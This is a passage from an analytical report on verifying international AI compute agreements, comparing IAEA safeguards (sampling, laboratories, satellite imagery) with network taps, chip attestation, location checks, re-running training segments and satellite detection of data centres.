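- Over a day: about 432 billion gigabytes.

Real traffic would be lower, but still too much to store. A tap can instead compute a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the data changes. One 32-byte hash for every gigabyte would come to 160 megabytes a second, or about 14 terabytes a day, which would fit on one large hard drive. In practice, an auditor can't read the model from the hashes. If the operator later presents the data, or the auditor recreates them by re-running part of the job, the auditor can use the hashes to check whether they match what crossed the cable.

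Taps are the least mature of the external instruments. Baker and colleagues list both the devices and the analysis as open problems, though they suggest that engineers could retrofit some taps to existing chips. Unless suitable devices already exist, someone must design and manufacture them. The analysis is harder, because it requires working out how to show from the traffic that the cluster ran the declared workload and nothing else.

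A tap also records only the links it is attached to. The eight chips inside one server usually communicate over internal connections, which a tap on the external cable doesn't reach. This matters less for large jobs, because a secret run on 1,000 chips would occupy 125 servers, which would normally have to exchange data over the network. Training methods that need less communication would leave less for a tap to record.

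Operators have good reason to fear a device that copies their most valuable secrets, and auditors to distrust one that the operator supplied. Baker and colleagues want both parties to vet the devices and limit what they can do. One way to vet them is to have many identical units and let each party dismantle a random share. If five of 20 taps contained a hidden transmitter, a party that took apart 10 would have a 98% chance of picking at least one of them. If only one tap were altered, the chance would be 50%. Dismantling wouldn't help if all 20 shared a flaw that the examiners failed to recognise.

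### Attestation by the chip

Auditors could get a signed statement from a chip instead of watching it from outside. Fleet Intelligence, the monitoring software behind the location checks that NVIDIA plans for foreign neoclouds, is a working commercial example. The owner installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. The agent collects readings such as power, temperature, utilisation and errors, and sends them to a cloud service that NVIDIA manages. It can't change the server's settings, and its source code is public so that customers can inspect it.

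According to NVIDIA, attestation starts with the agent obtaining measurements of the GPU's firmware and configuration, which the chip signs with a key that traces back to NVIDIA. A verification service compares the measurements with the values NVIDIA expects and returns a pass or a fail. The check runs daily or whenever the owner asks for it. A pass means the chip is genuine and its approved firmware has not been altered.

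In an agreement between rival states, the supplier would be the weak point. NVIDIA makes the chip, issues the key, publishes the expected values and runs the service that decides whether the chip passes. The American government might accept that, but China would have little reason to, and the positions would be reversed for Chinese chips. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security challenges for checks inside chips. The IAEA's cameras also come from manufacturers in particular countries, but an outside expert can examine a camera much more thoroughly than a processor with 80 billion transistors.

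Attestation in Fleet Intelligence works only on NVIDIA's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. The service monitors older Hopper chips, including the H100 and H200, but doesn't produce a signed attestation result for them. Passing attestation also doesn't show whether an operator is following the use rule, since the same approved firmware can run both permitted and forbidden models.

A signed count of the operations performed would be more useful to an auditor. The H100 already has counters for operations, memory accesses, data traffic and power, but its designers meant them for finding faults, and software can access them. Ansari considers them the cheapest basis for metering and the weakest against a hostile operator. Another design would spread thousands of small security blocks across the chip. At 10,000 blocks of 40,000 transistors each, they would take up 0.5% of an H100's transistors. This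 would avoid a single point of failure but leave each block physically exposed. The third option is the guarantee processor mentioned earlier, inside a tamper-proof enclosure. It is easier to protect, but all of the chip's traffic has to pass through it, and nobody has yet published how much that would slow the chip.

Ansari suggests using the existing counters for domestic regulation, where operators cooperate, and enclosed processors where the stakes are higher. He cites an estimate that full on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. If chip companies started at the end of 2026, the mechanisms would become widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

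### Remote location checks

A location check measures how long a chip takes to answer a message from a server whose position the auditor knows. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres per second, or 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the answer arrives after time t, the chip can be no farther away than:

distance = 200 km × t ÷ 2, with t in milliseconds

An answer within one millisecond puts the chip within 100 kilometres of the server that queried it. Delays in cables and switches can make a chip look farther away than it is, but a genuine answer cannot make it look closer, because no signal travels faster than light. Several servers in different places would narrow the area further. The chip has to sign its answer to prove where it came from, so the check is only as trustworthy as the signing key.

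Small delays limit the precision. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology gives the best accuracy as 20 miles (about 32 kilometres), which corresponds to a round trip of 0.32 milliseconds. To distinguish a declared data centre from a warehouse five kilometres away, the auditor would have to detect a difference of 0.05 milliseconds, and ordinary network equipment can easily add that much delay. An auditor's server inside the data centre would give a more precise location than one in another city.

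According to Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026), Reuters revealed NVIDIA's chip-tracking system in December 2025 and reported that the communication delay between a chip and the company's servers could show which country the chip was in. The system, Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in May 2026. In early November, Bloomberg reported that cloud companies in Southeast Asia now had to enrol to become official NVIDIA partners. On 30 November, NVIDIA announced a wider requirement for neoclouds outside the United States. According to *Nvidia to deploy tracking tech, appoint security executives to tighten chip oversight*, a Reuters report in The Standard, the system covers more than 100,000 GPUs and lets customers verify the identity and location of their hardware for audits by the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces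 export controls.

That is about as many chips as our example site holds, and roughly 0.5% of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Epoch AI estimates exist. NVIDIA's product description explains attestation step by step but not how the location check works. Voltgrid News notes that no outside party has confirmed the company's numbers. It also relays a warning that well-resourced adversaries could fake a chip's location.

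Accounts differ on what data NVIDIA receives. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance* quotes TechCrunch as saying that the tool sends no data directly to NVIDIA and cannot identify smuggled stock by itself. NVIDIA says the agent streams readings to a service that NVIDIA manages. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* says that NVIDIA doesn't automatically receive location data from every customer, which may explain the difference. An international auditor would need to settle in writing what NVIDIA receives, because foreign governments would find it hard to accept a regime in which the manufacturer could see every customer's fleet.

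Smuggled chips are the hardest case, because whoever has them is unlikely to enrol them. A chip that has left a declared site will usually stop responding. To use that as evidence, the auditor needs a register of every chip that should respond. Even with a register, if 0.1% of our site's chips were offline for ordinary reasons on a given day, 100 would be unresponsive. The auditor could ignore short gaps and send someone to find any chip that stayed unresponsive for, say, two weeks. The IAEA does something comparable with its own equipment, using the data link to take stock of instruments in the field so that inspectors have less to check in person.

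CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that NVIDIA still plans to visit customers after delivery to confirm that the chips are where they should be. American prosecutors allege that one smuggling network used replica servers to deceive inspectors, though no court has yet decided the claim. A replica might pass a visual check, but it couldn't produce a valid signature. Remote checks and visits therefore compensate for each other's failures fairly well, as long as the inspector has the hardware produce a signature during the visit.

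### Pilots on one or a few racks

Fleet Intelligence covers the most chips, but it wasn't designed to check an agreement between governments. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes two smaller projects that come closer to that purpose. Amodo, which wrote it, is a hardware engineering firm and so has a commercial interest in the subject.

Amodo's own pilot puts network taps on a rack of NVIDIA H200 chips, as part of a system for re-running declared work. The firm is also working on hashing network traffic, analysing power use, designing taps and wiping memory. Lucid Computing, a startup, has fitted instruments to racks of H100 servers in a research cluster. A government-funded red team, whose job is to defeat the instruments, has technical authority over the test plan and publishes the results, including failures. Amodo describes both projects as under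 way and gives no results for either.

The arrangement at Lucid is especially valuable because the people trying to break the system decide how to test it. This resembles the vulnerability analysis the IAEA requires for shared instruments. Both projects also use Hopper chips, which Fleet Intelligence can't attest. Many of these chips will remain in use for years, so external instruments that work on them would fill a gap.

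Testing is still at the scale of one rack, a two-thousandth of our example site. A test on a rack can show whether a tap copies traffic accurately and whether a skilled attacker can defeat it, but not how well the system copes with traffic among thousands of racks, dozens of repairs a day or an operator with a month to prepare. Amodo also asks companies and governments which claims they most want to verify, such as that a set of chips is doing only inference or that training follows agreed code. Engineers need an answer before they can finish the designs, because some instruments help verify several claims and others only one.

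### Combining the instruments

The table gives my reading of the evidence for each instrument as it would serve the three example rules, assuming that the data are authentic:

| Instrument | Location rule | Shutdown rule | Use rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras | Good for removals | Good for access to idle racks | Almost nothing |
| Power meters | Weak | Very good | A loose limit on hidden work |
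| Network taps | Weak | Some help | Potentially the best, once the analysis exists |
| Attestation | Good for identity | None while the chip is off | Firmware only, unless chips gain secure counters |
| Location checks | Good for the country, poor for the building | None while the chip is off | Nothing |

A chip that is switched off can't sign anything or answer a message, so verifying the shutdown rule requires cameras, meters and seals, the instruments closest to those the IAEA already uses. The use rule depends on taps and on counters inside the chip, which have no equivalent in nuclear safeguards.

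The IAEA's data-handling methods carry over to data centres more widely than its sensors do. A digital signature authenticates a power reading in the same way as a radiation reading, and the IAEA has decades of practice in protecting devices left for years in the inspected party's buildings. Its rules for joint use of equipment would need only modest changes. Radiation detectors would have no role, and the staff who interpret their readings would have to learn a different subject.

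The practice of layering sensors also transfers, but its value depends on whether the sensors fail independently. Suppose a camera, a power meter and a network tap each have a 30% chance of missing a violation. If the failures are independent, all three will miss it only 2.7% of the time. But if there is also a 10% chance that a single event, such as a flaw in shared software, disables all three, the figure rises to about 12%. Auditors would do better to buy the three instruments from different makers, give them separate keys and send their data over separate links, even though a single integrated system would be cheaper to run.

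## Analytical laboratories and the re-running of computations

Cameras, meters and taps record events as they happen. Nuclear inspectors can also gather evidence afterwards by taking a sample from a plant and sending it to a laboratory. The IAEA runs laboratories at Seibersdorf, near Vienna, and shares the work with a network of national ones.

The laboratories handle two main kinds of sample. Nuclear material samples come from the uranium or plutonium that a plant has declared. They usually contain grams of uranium, or milligrams to micrograms of plutonium (Wagman, *Detecting Nuclear Material Smaller Than a Pin*, 2022). In destructive analysis, chemists use up the sample to measure how much of each element and isotope it contains. Analysts then compare the results with the operator's figures as part of the material balance.

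Inspectors collect environmental samples by wiping dust from surfaces with a cotton cloth 10 cm square. A laboratory then looks for uranium and plutonium among the particles. Wagman reports that the method can detect less than a trillionth of a gram. A trillionth of a gram of uranium contains about 2.5 billion atoms. Inspectors use these samples mainly to find activities that a state hasn't declared.

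The IAEA adopted environmental sampling in the 1990s, after inspectors had missed a weapons programme in Iraq. Some of the programme's prototype facilities had even shared sites with safeguarded civilian ones, according to *Environmental Monitoring for Nuclear Safeguards*, a 1995 report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. Laboratory analysis of samples later played a key part in disproving Iraq's cover stories.

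### One swipe, from collection to result

Two inspectors take each swipe. One handles the dirty cloth and the other the clean equipment, which reduces the risk of contamination. Before they start, they swipe their own clothing. If that control swipe contains uranium, analysts will know that the inspectors may have brought particles from another plant.

The inspector seals each cloth in its own plastic bag, puts the bags and the paperwork in a larger one, and delivers the package by hand or ships it securely. Laboratory staff relabel each sample so that the scientists who analyse it don't know where it came from. The staff screen the sample for radioactivity, and an IAEA information analyst then assigns it to at least two laboratories with specific instructions.

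The laboratories use two techniques. In bulk analysis, which takes three to four weeks per sample, they dissolve the whole cloth and measure the total uranium and plutonium and their average isotopic composition. In particle analysis, which usually takes a few days, they vacuum particles off the cloth and measure them one at a time. The average from bulk analysis can hide a highly enriched particle. For example, if a cloth carries 999 particles of natural uranium and one equally heavy particle at 60% enrichment, the average is about 0.77% uranium-235, barely above the natural 0.71%. Particle analysis would reveal the enriched particle if the laboratory picked it out.

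Demand for laboratory analysis is growing. The IAEA collected 473 environmental samples in 2021, 516 in 2022, 600 in 2023 and 633 in 2024. Laboratories analysed 1,240 subsamples from the 2024 samples, or almost two per sample. That year the IAEA also took 582 nuclear material samples for accounting and 99 to characterise material.

Seibersdorf analyses most of the nuclear material, but *The IAEA Network of Analytical Laboratories (NWAL) and the Need to Expand* says that Seibersdorf has capacity for no more than 20% of the swipes. The paper also says that the number of swipes doubled in a decade while the network hardly grew. The network then had 25 laboratories outside the Agency. At the end of 2024 it had 26, with three more going through qualification.

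Those 26 laboratories belong to 13 countries and the European Commission. China, Russia and the United States all have laboratories in the network, so the IAEA already relies on rival states to analyse evidence about third countries. To make this safe, it combines anonymous samples, duplicate analysis and quality control. The IAEA runs regular comparison exercises to test whether laboratories get the right answer with each of the main techniques. Member states also supply reference materials of known composition so that laboratories can check their instruments.

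The IAEA analyses some samples on site instead of sending them to Austria. It runs a laboratory jointly with Japan at Rokkasho to analyse material from the large reprocessing plant there. Inspectors can also measure samples at enrichment plants with a portable system called COMPUCEA, which avoids the delay of shipping them.

### Evidence that outlasts the activity

Such traces can survive a building's renovation. In 2003 Iran at first refused to let inspectors take swipes at a workshop of the Kalaye Electric Company in Tehran, then relented in August after substantially renovating the building. The swipes still contained particles of low-enriched and highly enriched uranium, and in October Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges there with uranium gas.

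Iran said that the particles had arrived on imported centrifuge parts. When the IAEA later examined parts from Pakistan, the results broadly supported this for most of the highly enriched particles. A swipe can show that a material was present and how enriched it was, but analysts need other evidence to work out where it came from, so the particles alone did not prove that Iran had made highly enriched uranium.

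Even so, the inspectors learned about work that Iran had hidden in a building they had never monitored, although Iran had tried to remove the evidence. Such findings can stay unresolved for years. At the end of 2024, uranium particles from two undeclared Iranian locations were still unexplained, and the IAEA said it couldn't vouch that Iran's programme was peaceful until Iran had clarified them. That year the IAEA also took swipe samples at three places in Syria allegedly connected to a suspected reactor that Israel had bombed in 2007.

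Inspectors cannot take a swipe sample from a chip to find traces of last year's training run. While the chip is running, its memory holds pieces of the model and the data, but new work overwrites them, and they disappear soon after the power goes off. The finished model remains as a file, which the operator can move, copy or delete. An expert might be able to tell from wear that a chip had been used heavily, but not what it had computed.

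An auditor therefore has to arrange for records to be kept before any violation occurs. If an operator trains a forbidden model before the agreement starts, or on chips that nobody monitors, no laboratory can reconstruct the run from the hardware. The ability to reconstruct past activity from physical evidence is probably the most important thing that nuclear safeguards have and compute audits will lack.

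### Re-running a sample of the work

An auditor with a record of a computation can repeat part of it and see whether it gives the same result. This is called recomputation, and nuclear inspectors can't do it with the activities they inspect. An operator can write anything in a log of past workloads, but would have difficulty inventing the intermediate states of a training run without doing the training.

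*SciCheck* (2026), a framework for checking the integrity of deep learning research, builds on an earlier idea called proof-of-learning. It works in four steps:

1. The trainer divides the run into segments, each containing a fixed number of updates to the model. For each segment the trainer saves the complete state at the start, a list of the data used, and the model's weights (its parameters) at the end.
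2. The trainer commits to these states by publishing a hash. It hashes every state, then hashes the hashes in pairs, and so on until a single one is left. The structure is called a Merkle tree and the last hash is its root. Changing any state would change the root.
3. Once the trainer has published the root, a random draw selects the segments to check.
4. The verifier loads the starting state of each selected segment, repeats the updates with the same data, and measures how far the result is from the weights to which the trainer committed.

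The order of steps 2 and 3 matters most. A trainer who knew which segments the verifier would select could compute those honestly and invent the rest. *SciCheck* therefore takes its random numbers from something that doesn't exist until after the commitment, such as the next block of a blockchain. Two governments could achieve the same effect without a blockchain. Each would choose a secret number and publish its hash, and once the operator had committed, both would reveal their numbers and add them. As long as one number was random, neither side could have predicted the sum.

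The timing of the commitment also matters. In *OVIG* (2026), the trainer publishes the root after the whole run, so it has the entire training period to prepare a false history. *OVIG* compensates by fixing the order of the data before training starts, which leaves the trainer fewer choices to exploit. Fixing the order in advance would be awkward for a large developer whose engineers change the data or the settings partway through. *SciCheck* requires a commitment after every epoch, or full pass through the data. Large language models often see most of their data only once, so one epoch could be the whole run. Daily commitments seem safer for an international agreement.

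### When an honest re-run gives a different answer

Two runs of the same program can end with slightly different numbers even if nobody has tampered with either, because chips round off. For example, 32-bit floating-point numbers keep about seven significant digits, so 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 if the chip adds the 1 first, and 1 if it does the subtraction first. Thousands of chips working together may add their results in whatever order they arrive, and training can amplify the differences with each update.

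*SciCheck* limits the problem by restarting each segment from the committed state, so that differences can't build up across the run. It then divides the gap between the re-run's result and the committed result by the distance the weights moved during the segment. If the weights moved 10 units and the re-run ended 0.1 units from the committed result, the ratio is 1%. If a cheat had moved the weights 10 units in an arbitrary direction instead of training, the gap would typically be at least 10 units, for a ratio of 100% or more.

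The auditor still has to choose a tolerance between those extremes. A tolerance that is too loose leaves some room to cheat. If it is so tight that one honest segment in 1,000 fails, an auditor who checks 299 segments has a 26% chance of at least one false alarm. A second laboratory could re-run any segment that failed. This would clear segments that failed because of an accident in the first re-run, but not those that are inherently unstable and fail everywhere.

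Engineers can also remove the differences at the source. *Training Witnesses* (2026) treats training as a deterministic procedure, in which the trainer records every random seed and the same inputs always produce the same output. Evidence from one experiment suggests this works for inference. In 2025 engineers at Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, sent one prompt 1,000 times to a large language model at settings that should always give the same answer, and got 80 different answers. They rewrote the software so that the number of simultaneous requests no longer affected the order of the additions, and all 1,000 answers matched. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, their deterministic version took 42 seconds and the ordinary one 26, a slowdown of about 60% that an operator would notice. Matching results on one kind of chip also don't guarantee a match on another.

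Exact agreement matters if the auditor's network taps store only hashes, because a re-run that differed by a single digit would then fail just as an invented one would. Without deterministic software, the operator would have to keep the original traffic for the selected moments. The auditor would check this traffic against the hash, then compare it with the re-run, allowing for rounding differences.

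If rounding changes one word of a language model's answer, everything after it may change too. The auditor can keep an early difference from spoiling the rest of the comparison by giving the model the recorded answer and checking at each word whether the model would have been likely to produce it.

### What re-running costs

The cost depends mostly on how finely the operator divides the run. Take the model described earlier, with 100 billion parameters and a training run of 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Assume that a saved state takes 12 bytes per parameter, or 1.2 terabytes, and that a cheat has invented 1% of the segments. The IAEA's sampling formula gives the number that an auditor must re-run for a 95% chance of selecting at least one false segment:

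| Segments in the run | FLOP in each | Storage for all states | Segments to re-run | Share of original compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 10^22 | 720 TB | 236 | 39% |
| 6,000 | 10^21 | 7,200 TB | 293 | 4.9% |
| 60,000 | 10^20 | 72,000 TB | 299 | 0.5% |

Shorter segments take less compute to check but require far more storage. *SciCheck* limits the storage by letting the trainer delete the states that the draw didn't select. This run would take about 17 days on 10,000 of our site's chips at 40% utilisation. With 60,000 segments and a daily draw, the operator would have to store only about 4,100 terabytes of states awaiting a draw at any time.

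*Training Witnesses* describes the effort as the probability that the auditor checks any given step of a run. If that probability is 1%, the auditor repeats about 1% of the work and has about a 95% chance of checking at least one of 300 false steps.

Checking a whole site for one large violation is cheaper still. Suppose our operator declares 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP of work over a quarter but has invented 10^25 of it, to free the chips for a secret run:

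- Segments of 10^20 FLOP declared: 3.1 million.
- False segments: 100,000, or about 3.2%.
- Segments to re-run for a 95% chance of selecting a false one: 93.
- Compute needed: 9.3 × 10^21 FLOP, or 0.003% of the declared total.

A cluster of 128 chips like the site's own could do this in just over two days. The auditor's share is so small because the number of checks depends on the fraction of the work that is false and hardly at all on the total amount of work. The calculation assumes that the operator can save and reproduce every kind of declared workload, including inference, but nobody has shown that this is possible at this scale.

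### Trusted clusters

The auditor needs somewhere to re-run the computations. The operator wouldn't send its model to a foreign government's computers, and the auditor can't rely on the operator's. Baker and colleagues propose trusted clusters, which are small groups of chips that both parties can physically secure, and they describe building them as one of the open infrastructure challenges. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order".

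Two governments could guard a room with 128 chips for re-running computations much more thoroughly than a hall with 100,000. The IAEA's laboratory at Rokkasho is a useful precedent for putting this room on the data centre's own site, so that the model never has to leave. Protecting the operator's secrets is a separate, hard problem.

If the original work ran on 10,000 chips, a cluster of 128 re-running it would by default split the arithmetic differently and do the additions in a different order. The software would have to reproduce the original order, or the auditor would have to accept a looser match. The cluster would probably also need the same model of chip, which brings back the problem of a supplier that one side distrusts. Two clusters with chips from different countries would be less likely to share a hidden flaw, but their results would also agree less closely.

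### What a matching result leaves open

A match shows that the declared calculation produces the declared result, but not where the calculation took place. An operator could do the declared training on hidden chips, copy the saved states to the declared site, and use the declared chips for something else. As with the particles in Tehran, the auditor has to establish where the states came from by other means. Network taps that recorded the traffic at the time would help, since copied states would not match the hashes of that traffic.

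The operator might also design a program to pass, such as one that contains a finished forbidden model and moves the weights a little closer to it at each step. Every segment would reproduce perfectly, yet no real training would have happened. *Training Witnesses* addresses this by limiting the length of the shortest description of the training procedure, so that the information in the model has to come from the data. That length is impossible to calculate in general, but it cannot exceed the size of the code file. A model with 100 billion parameters at two bytes each takes up 200 gigabytes, which would not fit in a training program of a few megabytes. The operator could still hide information in the training data. Baker and colleagues list testing for code and data designed to fool partial re-running as an unsolved problem.

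Cryptography may one day make re-running unnecessary. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else, so an operator could prove that it had followed the agreed procedure while keeping the model private. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a scheme that produces a proof for each training step and combines these into one short proof. The scheme covers only fine-tuning that adjusts a small set of parameters added to an existing model. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, explains that training is much harder to prove than inference because it is longer, often randomised and much more complex, and each step depends on the one before. It describes current research as an attempt to get beyond toy workloads. Sampling and re-running is much closer to being usable for large runs.

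### Checking a chip against its design

Recomputation, attestation and signed counters assume that the chips do what their designers say. A manufacturer, or a government with access to the factory, could add a hidden circuit that falsifies a counter or leaks a key. Hardware forensics means examining the chip itself for such changes, and it is the closest AI counterpart to destructive analysis.

An auditor would choose chips at random, strip away their layers and photograph the layers with an electron microscope. Software would then reconstruct the circuits and compare them with the design files. Baker and colleagues call this comparison hardware design attestation and list it as an unsolved research challenge.

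An H100 die measures about 800 square millimetres, so photographing one layer at one pixel every 10 nanometres takes 8 trillion pixels. An instrument that captured 100 million pixels a second would need 22 hours per layer, and a modern chip has more than a dozen layers. Features smaller than 10 nanometres would need finer images.

The number of chips to examine depends on how widely the manufacturer has spread the change. If every chip contains it, one is enough. If only 1,000 of our site's chips do, the sample is the same 300 as in the chip count, but the auditor would have to destroy them, which would cost about $9 million in H100s before any laboratory work. Sampling chips at the factory would spread that cost over many sites. A perfect match would prove only that the factory had followed the design. Somebody else must check the design for deliberate weaknesses, which requires the manufacturer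 to disclose the design.

### Laboratories for AI compute

The IAEA's procedures for samples would need little change for either kind of AI laboratory. Auditors could select segments and chips at random, send each chip under seal, and check on arrival that the hash of each saved state matches the committed one. The hash is better than a seal in one respect, because it reveals a change to the data no matter who handled it in transit.

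Duplicate analysis would work well for chips, since two laboratories can examine two chips from the same batch. It would be harder for segments of a computation, because each segment contains the model, and re-running it in several countries would increase the chances of theft. The IAEA can send a relabelled cloth to China or the United States because the dust on it reveals no secrets worth stealing. For segments, a better arrangement would be two separately built clusters at the operator's site, each with its own staff and software.

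Relabelling would achieve less for the same reason. An analyst with access to the data could easily guess whose model it was. Blind controls would be more useful. The auditing body could mix in segments it had prepared itself, some correct and some with a known falsification, and see which ones the cluster's staff reported. If the staff caught 45 of 50 false segments, their miss rate would be about 10%, and the body could increase the number of checks to allow for it.

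Those controls depend on reference standards, and the AI field has none comparable to certified uranium. A useful set would include complete training runs on each major type of chip, measurements of how much results vary when a run is repeated honestly, and examples of every known way to cheat. It would also include chips with deliberately altered circuits for hardware forensics. Work on the runs could begin before any treaty, because some developers publish their models, training code and data, leaving no secrets to protect. A national institute could repeat segments of such a run on different chips and publish the differences, which negotiators could use to set a tolerance.

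## Satellite imagery and open sources in the search for undeclared data centres

Every method described so far starts from a site auditors know about. An operator could pass the chip count, the compute balance and the re-running of computations at its declared data centre while doing forbidden training at an undeclared one.

Before the 1990s, nuclear inspectors mostly checked declared material at declared sites. They didn't uncover Iraq's weapons programme until after the 1991 Gulf War, although Iraq belonged to the NPT and accepted their inspections. Governments then made it a goal of safeguards to check that states' declarations were complete as well as correct, which led to the additional protocol in 1997. The protocol gives inspectors more access, but they still can't visit every building in a country, so the IAEA uses satellite images and open sources to help decide where to look.

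### What IAEA analysts collect

The IAEA lists four routine uses of commercial satellite imagery: checking the information that states supply, planning field visits, monitoring changes at nuclear sites, and identifying possible undeclared activities. Analysts check a state's information largely by comparing it with imagery. A state with an additional protocol must describe each building on its nuclear sites, so an analyst can look at a recent image and ask about any building the state didn't describe.

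Analysts also watch places that inspectors can't reach. In February 2026 the IAEA told Iran that commercial satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic around the entrance to the tunnels at Isfahan that had held uranium enriched to 20% and 60%. The images didn't show what the vehicles were carrying, so the Agency still needed access to find out whether the uranium had moved.

The Agency acquired 1,795 images in 2022, 1,768 in 2023 and more than 2,800 in 2025, a rise of nearly 60% since 2023. An even spread would give each of the 190 states under safeguards only about 15 images a year. That is enough to monitor known places and follow up leads, but far too few to scan whole countries.

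Most of the images analysts use look like ordinary photographs taken from above, and the best commercial ones have pixels about 30 centimetres across. Radar satellites send out microwave pulses and record the echoes, so they work at night and through cloud. Thermal sensors measure heat but show less detail. HotSat-2, a commercial thermal satellite launched in March 2026, has a resolution of 3.5 metres at best.

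The Open Source Information System, the IAEA's internal database of public material, covers much of what satellite images don't show. The software tags each item with its country, facility, author and stage of the nuclear fuel cycle, and a machine-learning model predicts how relevant it is to safeguards. The database can also store photographs, video and audio. According to Krawec, each analyst is responsible for a set of countries and spends between five minutes and an hour a day checking the entries, which feed into the annual review of each state's nuclear programme.

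According to the IAEA's *Information collection and evaluation*, the information governments volunteer about other states makes up a very small part of the Agency's total, and analysts validate it before using it.

### Estimating power from cooling equipment

Researchers outside government already do similar work on data centres. Epoch AI maintains a public database of large AI sites, and its *Methodology* explains how staff find and measure them. Three features together distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: rows of cooling units with fans on the roof or around the building, backup generators (usually diesel) along its sides, and a substation connecting the site to the grid.

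Analysts count the cooling units, measure their fans and floor space, and estimate how much heat each can remove, using a statistical model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of products. They then calculate:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

IT power is the electricity that the computing equipment can draw. The cooling overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as power supplies and lighting. Peak PUE (power usage effectiveness) is the ratio of the whole site's power capacity to its IT power. Epoch AI normally assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else.

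At a Google building in Omaha, analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model's estimate of their combined capacity was 210.5 megawatts, nearly the same as the figure in a permit document. Epoch AI expects 80% of its estimates of IT power to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. That may be a little optimistic, because the team adjusted the model using some of the same reference data it used to measure the errors.

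Misidentifying equipment causes much larger errors. Analysts initially mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for evaporative cooling towers, and the model estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle first in November 2026, with about 1,037 megawatts of IT power. Colossus 2 has about 946 megawatts and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene about 824. Each figure exceeds the city of San Diego's average power use of about 800 megawatts, and sites this large cannot be hidden from satellites.

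Images can also expose false or premature claims about a known site. In January 2026 Elon Musk announced that Colossus 2 was operational as the world's first gigawatt training cluster. Satellite images suggested that it had only 350 megawatts of cooling, according to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* reports a similar discrepancy at a data centre in Ajman, United Arab Emirates. The developer said on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but an image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, and the frame was only nearing completion in August. The developer may have meant something else by "steel structures". IAEA analysts compare declarations with images in the same way.

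### How small a site can images reveal?

Our example site, at 140 megawatts including cooling, would have 100 to 117 megawatts of IT power under Epoch AI's two assumptions. That is close to the smallest size the database normally includes. The site would need four or five cooling towers like those in Omaha, and an analyst looking at the right place should recognise it.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that a comparable campus in Inner Mongolia, China, has 170 megawatts of IT power. Analysts judged that buildings there had started up because satellite images showed coloured smears on the cooling fans. These smears appear when the blades are turning, because the satellite records each colour at a slightly different moment. In one image, the analysts also noticed condensed water vapour above the towers. Another zone of the campus lacked the cooling capacity they expect for AI.

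If analysts estimated our site's power at 140 megawatts and could be off by a factor of 1.4 in either direction, the true figure would be between 100 and 196 megawatts, enough for about 71,000 to 140,000 chips. An auditor could use that estimate to reject a declaration of 10,000 chips, but not to detect 5,000 extra ones.

Smaller sites are much harder to find. The Federation of American Scientists limits its guide mainly to sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, because smaller ones may occupy existing buildings with none of the usual features. The table shows how much computing that leaves out, using our site's chips at 40% utilisation:

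| Site power | Chips | Days to reach 10^25 FLOP | What images offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 MW | 1,000 | 289 | Almost nothing without a tip-off |
| 14 MW | 10,000 | 29 | Weak evidence, even at a suspected address |
| 50 MW | 35,700 | 8 | Useful if the site has the usual features |
| 140 MW | 100,000 | 3 | A recognisable site and a rough size |

The last column is a judgement based on the two organisations' stated limits, since neither has measured detection rates by size. A site of 1,000 chips needs 20 racks and about a twentieth of the cooling that one Omaha tower provides. It could occupy one floor of a working factory and add a few cooling units to those already on the roof, without any need to clear land or build a substation. Yet 1,000 chips is the significant quantity suggested earlier, and a site just below 50 megawatts could hold 35 times as many.

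A determined state could also disguise a larger site. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious cooling fans outside, but Epoch AI says one can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips are packed more densely. That would make new sites easier to recognise, but a violator could accept an inefficient layout to stay hidden. It might also build beside a steelworks, where another substation and more cooling equipment would attract little attention.

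Finding an unknown data centre is harder than measuring a known one. Epoch AI usually begins with a company announcement, a news report or a database entry. Its staff read, for example, that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, then searched images of the county for newly cleared land and for buildings like those at a known Amazon site in Indiana. The Federation of American Scientists considers optical images poorly suited to finding data centres without a prior lead, and automated detection mainly conceptual for now.

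Buying enough sharp images to search a whole country would be very expensive. The Federation puts the price at roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. At the lowest price, covering China's 9.6 million square kilometres once would cost about $144 million, close to the €152 million regular budget for all IAEA safeguards in 2022. Analysts could begin with free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites, whose ten-metre pixels can show land clearing and large new buildings, then buy sharper images of suspicious sites. Analysts might find a new campus in open country this way, but not chips installed in an old factory.

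### Enrichment plants and reactors compared with data centres

A secret centrifuge plant can be even less conspicuous than a small data centre. Producing one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium from natural uranium takes roughly 5,000 separative work units, the standard measure of enrichment effort. Each unit takes about 50 kilowatt-hours, so a plant that did this in a year would draw less than 30 kilowatts on average, excluding lighting and ventilation. A 1,000-chip data centre would draw nearly 50 times as much.

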